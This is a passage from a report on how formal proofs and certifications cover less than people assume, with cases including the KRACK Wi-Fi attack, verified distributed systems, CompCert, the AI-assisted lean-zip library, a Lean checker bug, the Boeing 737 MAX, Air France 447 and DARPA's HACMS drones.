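The best-supported wording states a specific gap in the evidence and what it means for the reader. Of Cherla's five statements, the one with the largest effect said that Zenova had only shrunk tumours, and that nobody knew whether it helped patients feel better or live longer. A statement that researchers had followed patients for only a short time had no clear effect. The difference between the two results could be due to chance, but the first statement resembles the explanation that worked for the cholesterol drugs.

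Absolute numbers convey a benefit better than relative ones. Schwartz and Woloshin cite an advertisement claiming that the drug Lipitor cut the risk of stroke by "nearly half", when the risk fell from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years. Many studies have found that patients and doctors overestimate a benefit when they see only the relative figure. A developer could similarly advertise that a proof reduces wrong doses by 57%, but "from 10 to about 4 in 10,000" would give a nurse a basis for deciding what to check. The numbers can be given as percentages alone, since a national trial found that these worked at least as well as percentages combined with frequencies.

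Words whose ordinary meaning goes beyond their official one, such as "breakthrough", are also worth avoiding, and "verified" may be another. Replacing "verified" with a description of what was proved should help, though the evidence for this comes from research on drugs, not proofs.

For the dose program, the evidence would favour a statement such as "The calculation is proved correct for the weight on record. The program cannot detect a wrong weight, which occurs in about 4 of every 10,000 doses." The drug trials suggest that such a statement could change a choice people make right after reading it. But a nurse has to remember it for years, and drivers in one study tended to forget limitations they never encountered on the road, so the statement would probably do more good beside the weight on the screen than in the manual.

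## Cases in which a guarantee was narrower than it was taken to be

Evidence that people trusted a guarantee too far must include both a fault outside its scope and a record of someone who believed the broader claim, or at least made it. A bug in verified software or the crash of a certified aircraft is not enough by itself, because the people who used the system may have known exactly what the guarantee left out.

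A guarantee can fall short of what people need from it in five ways, any of which could affect the dose program.

| Type of gap | How it could affect the dose program |
|---|---|
| Wrong property | The proof shows that every dose is below a safe maximum, but not that it is the right dose |
| False assumption | The proof assumes a drug concentration that the hospital has never stocked |
| Unproved part | The program picks up the wrong weight from the patient's record |
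| Changed version | An update alters the calculation after the proof |
| Changed conditions | A children's ward starts using a formula that suits only adults |

### Proofs about Wi-Fi that left out a step

It is easy to prove the wrong property, even for a trivial program. In Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), Bryan Parno of Microsoft Research gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires each number in the output to be no greater than the next. Given 7, 3 and 5, the program should return 3, 5, 7, but a program that returned 1, 2 would also meet the specification, which does not require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

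WPA2, the standard that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks in 2017, had a subtler gap of this type. A device and an access point agree on a secret key by exchanging four messages, called the handshake, and then use the key to encrypt their traffic. In 2005 He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with or replays messages. Other researchers proved that the encryption is secure as long as the device never uses the same key twice with the same nonce, a number that should be different for every packet.

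In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. A device installs a new key when it receives the third message of the WPA2 handshake. If an attacker blocks the device's reply, the access point sends the third message again, and the device reinstalls the same key. This resets its packet counter to zero, and because the nonces come from that counter, the device starts to repeat them.

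The encryption turns the key and nonce into a string of secret numbers, k, and combines it with the message. In simplified form, the device sends a message m₁ as m₁ + k. If it repeats the nonce with the same key, it sends another message m₂ as m₂ + k, and an attacker who subtracts the second from the first gets m₁ − m₂ without knowing k. Some network traffic is predictable, so the attacker can often guess m₁ and work out m₂.

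The security proofs for the handshake and the encryption both remained true after the KRACK attack. The key stayed secret, and the encryption proof assumed that nonces do not repeat. The handshake proof did not model when or how often a device installs the key. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had looked closely at the handshake and the encryption, but apparently not at the connection between them.

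Vanhoef (2017), in *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, recalled a question from a PhD defence in July 2016 about whether WPA2 was really secure. The answer was "Seems so! No attacks in 14 years & proven secure." The 14 years without attacks were presumably part of the reason, but Vanhoef, one of the people best placed to know what the proofs covered, had also assumed that proofs of two parts of WPA2 showed the whole to be secure.

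### Bugs around the proofs in distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems store copies of the same data on several computers and follow a protocol that keeps the copies consistent when a machine crashes or the network malfunctions. The developers of all three had proved that their programs carried out these protocols correctly.

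| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving software crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Proved protocols | 0 | – |

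Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Several came from false assumptions. Verdi's developers had assumed that reading from the network once always returns a whole request. Chapar's developers had assumed a reliable network, although their servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. They correctly replied that their guarantee holds whenever the network behaves as the proof assumes, but that doesn't help anyone who runs the program on an ordinary network.

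One crash occurred even in code generated from Verdi's verified part. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory. The proof covered which list the function would return, but not how much memory the function would need.

In the clearest case, even specialists with IronFleet's full specification in front of them took it to cover more than it did. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew the specification didn't rule out duplicates and that their definition of correctness didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues admit that this was not obvious to them at first. There is no sign that anybody relied on one of the three prototypes in practice because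 of such a mistake.

The study also suggests how much proving protocols would help commercial software. The team sorted 555 bug reports from four widely used distributed systems that have no proofs. Only 12, or about 2%, concerned the protocols, while 230 concerned storage and 160 concerned management tools. If every bug did equal harm, proving the protocols would reduce the total by about 2%. Protocol bugs may do more harm than average because they can silently corrupt data, but someone who heard that such a system was "verified" would probably expect a much larger reduction than 2%.

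In some commercial systems, only the protocol's design has a formal specification, and programmers write the code by hand. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, describes faults in several such programs. It still considers a formal specification a great starting point and expects that programmers without one would make vastly more mistakes.

### A verified compiler under random testing

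A compiler translates the program people write into instructions for a processor. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, describe it as proved "to be exempt from miscompilation issues". In the next sentence, they say more exactly that the code it produces behaves as the meaning of the source program specifies.

Fonseca and colleagues compare their results with those of Yang and colleagues, who tested 11 C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in 2011. If the same program gave different results when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler had to be wrong. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, including six in its front end, which reads the source program and had no proof at the time. For example, CompCert compiled one short function to return 0 instead of 1.

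Another problem came from a false assumption about the hardware. The model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number too large to fit. The assembler, a separate program, caught the error. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

A later bug in the CompCert compiler fell outside its proof, which covered only programs compiled in one piece. Programmers usually compile files separately and then link them. Researchers extending the proof to separate compilation found a two-file program that printed 2 when it should have printed 0. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the places where errors could still enter, including the models of the source and machine languages and the compiler's use of outside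 algorithms.

Experts have also described CompCert's proof more broadly than the details support. In the abstract of *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) state that the proof ensures "the absence of exploitable bugs in the compiler". They evidently knew its limits, since they later describe the bugs that random testing had found, but someone who read only the abstract would not learn about those bugs.

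### AI-written software with a proof

AI systems can now write both a program and its proof. Between February and April 2026, the developer Kim Morrison and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check formal proofs. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, announced the result in *Lean* with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

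According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), lean-zip's main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte and then decompressing it with lean-zip returns exactly the original. But a program that returned its input unchanged both times would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem alone does not show that lean-zip makes files smaller or writes files that other programs can read. Evidence for that must come from elsewhere, such as the test suite that lean-zip passed, according to Lean (2026). The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip compressed itself, so it does not cover a damaged or malicious file from someone else.

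In April a researcher ran lean-zip 105 million times on automatically generated inputs, a method called fuzzing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports no memory errors in the application's own code, but the researcher found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the code that handles archives, which no specification covered, and it let an attacker make the program stop working. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proofs assume is correct.

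Some people described the guarantee too broadly. In the notes to a security podcast, *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*, sambowne and Spindler (2026) call lean-zip "entirely free of implementation bugs". The same notes explain that both bugs were outside the verified code, so the hosts understood the limit that their first description omitted. The researcher's title could make the guarantee seem narrower than it was. In a forum thread, bumbledraven's *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), one reader objected that the post reported no errors in the proved code.

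### What "checked in Lean" establishes

The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI posted that October came with proof code a computer could check.

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, explain that a small trusted program, the kernel, checks proofs that may come from an untrusted source. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. If the kernel works, a successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. The reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims in English. For example, if a file defined "prime" to include 1, it could contain a valid proof that doesn't establish the paper's claim about primes. A sorting specification that accepts 1, 2 as a sorted version of 7, 3, 5 has a similar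 flaw.

The checking software can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof of the theorem, which Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and the developers fixed it in 4.34.0-rc1. The theorem is true, but the genuine formal proof Anthropic had announced was 13 million lines of code, so few people would believe a proof of a few lines. A bogus proof of an obscure lemma would look much less suspicious.

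"Checked in Lean" means checked in a particular version of Lean, so a careful reader would rerun the check after a bug in Lean is fixed. Programmers have also written several independent kernels, the programs that check proofs. If a bug makes one kernel accept a bad proof, another may well reject it, though extra kernels don't help when the formal statement is wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall.

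The Boeing 737 MAX's certificate attested that the design met the airworthiness rules, but it rested partly on an assumption about pilots, as the proofs about ACAS X do. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the crew would recognise the problem and correct it with an existing procedure. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but without the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. The crews who crashed faced a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings at the same time, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

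Boeing changed MCAS during development. The first version could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and the final version by up to 2.5 degrees. The final version moved it at about 0.27 degrees per second, so the tail would move about 1.1 degrees if a pilot took 4 seconds to react, and the full 2.5 if the pilot took 10. Under the old limit, it would have moved no more than 0.6 degrees in either case. The change therefore made safety depend much more on how quickly pilots reacted. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its certification documents as the design changed.

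The crews can't have read too much into a guarantee about MCAS, because their manuals did not describe it. The FAA had agreed in 2016 to Boeing's request to leave it out, and pilots learned about the system after the first crash.

Boeing and the FAA made the broader claim. After the first crash, Boeing told the public that the 737 MAX was as safe as any aircraft ever flown. Two days after the second crash, the acting head of the FAA said that a review had found no systemic performance problems and no basis for grounding the aircraft. The FAA grounded it the next day. Boeing had an obvious commercial reason to reassure people, so its statement is weak evidence of what its engineers believed. The FAA's statement is better evidence of misplaced confidence, since the first crash had already cast doubt on the assumption about pilots.

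### Air France 447

In June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Normally, an A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. They can do this only in "normal law", a mode that depends on consistent airspeed readings. When ice crystals blocked the speed probes, the autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to "alternate law", which has no such protection. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the sea a few minutes later.

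Two guarantees did not cover the conditions of the flight that night. The speed probes met the certification requirements for icing, but the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found that those requirements did not represent the conditions aircraft meet at high altitude. The stall protection was designed to be unavailable in alternate law, so its absence was not a malfunction.

The BEA's final report (2012) concluded that the crew never recognised the stall, even though the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. One pilot had read "alternate law" aloud from the display, so the crew had at least seen that the mode had changed. The BEA thought the pilot at the controls might have shared the common belief that the aircraft could not stall, in which case the warning would have made no sense.

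That would be an especially dangerous case of over-reading, but it is the investigators' conjecture about someone who died. They also considered surprise, confusion with flying too fast, and a lack of training in manual flight at high altitude. The warning was confusing because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

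### The "unhackable" helicopter

People can exaggerate a guarantee even when nothing fails. HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, aimed to use formal verification to protect vehicles from hackers. Its researchers worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

Fisher and colleagues, who include the programme's founding manager, report that the team proved the quadcopter's new software had no memory errors of the kind that hackers exploit. The team also proved that the software would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender, and that any valid message that reached it would eventually affect the motors. On both aircraft, the seL4 microkernel kept unverified software, such as the camera program, apart from the flight controls. The team assumed that the hardware was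 correct and that attackers had no physical access. Its proofs did not cover jamming, which can stop messages from arriving.

Professional hackers had taken control of the original quadcopter in flight. After the team rebuilt the software, the hackers got the source code and six weeks to try again, and failed. In the next phase they had full control of the unverified part of the mission computer but still could not disrupt the flight of either aircraft. Hackers at the DEF CON conference in 2021 also failed, according to Gernot (2021) of the seL4 team.

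Journalists often called DARPA's drone software "unhackable". Engadget used the word in a 2015 headline, *The Pentagon wants unhackable drone helicopters by 2018*, before the work was finished. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reported that the quadcopter's software "turned out to be unhackable". Big Think introduced an interview with Fisher by saying there was now something hackers couldn't hack, but in the interview Fisher describes a thin layer of verified code with ordinary software running on top.

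The researchers were mostly more careful about what they claimed. Fisher and colleagues warn that formal methods "are not a magic wand" and that the results apply only if the assumptions hold. In the *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* article, Jeannette Wing of Microsoft Research calls it "ridiculous" to claim that an entire system is proved correct. Fox News reported a warning from DARPA officials that unintended interactions between correct components can create risks, which is how WPA2 failed.

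The broad claim came from the project as well as from journalists. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) quotes Darren Cofer, one of the project's researchers, as saying that the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". Without the assumptions about hardware and physical access, that claim is almost as broad as "unhackable".

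A claim can also become broader as one outlet passes it to the next. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography That Is Provably Secure* (2019) had a broad headline, but explained directly below it that EverCrypt, a set of cryptographic tools, was provably secure against known attacks. On Slashdot, a technology news site, the headline became "completely secure and free of bugs". A reader there objected that nobody had verified the programs that would use the tools. Schlicker and colleagues' model predicts this kind of loss of information.

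### Who believed the broader claim

| Case | Main type of gap | What failed | Broader claim on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPA2 | Wrong property | Encryption, after a device reinstalled its key | Vanhoef, a year before publishing the attack |
| IronFleet | Wrong property | Nothing, though a faulty version could pass verification | Fonseca and colleagues, at first |
| Verdi and Chapar | Unproved part, false assumption | Servers crashed or returned wrong data in tests | None found |
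| CompCert | Unproved part, changed conditions | Some programs came out wrong in tests | Its developers and Fisher and colleagues, in summaries |
| lean-zip | Unproved part | Archive code and Lean's runtime | Podcast notes |
| Lean 4.33.1 | False assumption (a sound checker) | Lean accepted a bogus proof | None found |
| Boeing 737 MAX | False assumption, changed version | Crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed | Boeing and the FAA |
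| Air France 447 | Changed conditions | The crew did not recognise a stall | None, but the BEA thought the belief possible |
| HACMS aircraft | None exposed | Nothing | Headlines and one researcher |

Most of these broad claims come from experts, companies or journalists, and hardly any come from the people who had to decide how closely to watch a system. Making a broad claim also doesn't prove that someone believes it, since a person who writes "unhackable" in a headline may know the word is too strong. Only Vanhoef and Fonseca's team clearly described their own mistaken belief, and they were specialists who later found the gap themselves.

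These cases show that all five types of gap occur and that short descriptions of a guarantee tend to omit its limits. They can't show how often people take a guarantee to cover more than it does, because people write about verified systems mostly when something goes wrong or the claim is spectacular. Users who knew a proof's limits and kept checking what it didn't cover would go unrecorded.

### How well the verified parts held

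The failures alone are not a good reason to ignore proofs. When a summary of Fonseca's study circulated on a mailing list for safety engineers, Faria (2017) replied in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that the quoted passage might mislead, and added the finding that none of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols. All four unverified systems in the study had protocol bugs within a year. The comparison is not quite fair, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users to find bugs, but the team had deliberately searched for protocol bugs.

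Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. A verified part can violate its stated property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verification tool also has a fault that hides the mistake. If 10% of a program's functions contain a mistake and verification misses 5% of those mistakes, only 0.5% of the functions still contain one.

Yang and colleagues found 124 bugs in the middle stages of GCC and LLVM, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. Both are popular compilers without correctness proofs. The researchers found no middle-stage bugs in CompCert, which has such proofs. By early 2011, after about six years of computing time, they could not get CompCert's newest development version to produce wrong code.

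Proofs have also helped to repair the gaps. After KRACK, researchers built a model of WPA2 in which nonces can repeat. They found the attack in the model and proved that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret. Green also concluded from the attack that engineers need more machine-assisted verification, preferably tied to the code that devices run.

Engineers can also test the parts of a system that a proof does not cover. Most of the bugs in the three distributed systems were in a few hundred lines of code at the boundaries of the proved parts. Fonseca's team built a set of tests for these boundaries that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.
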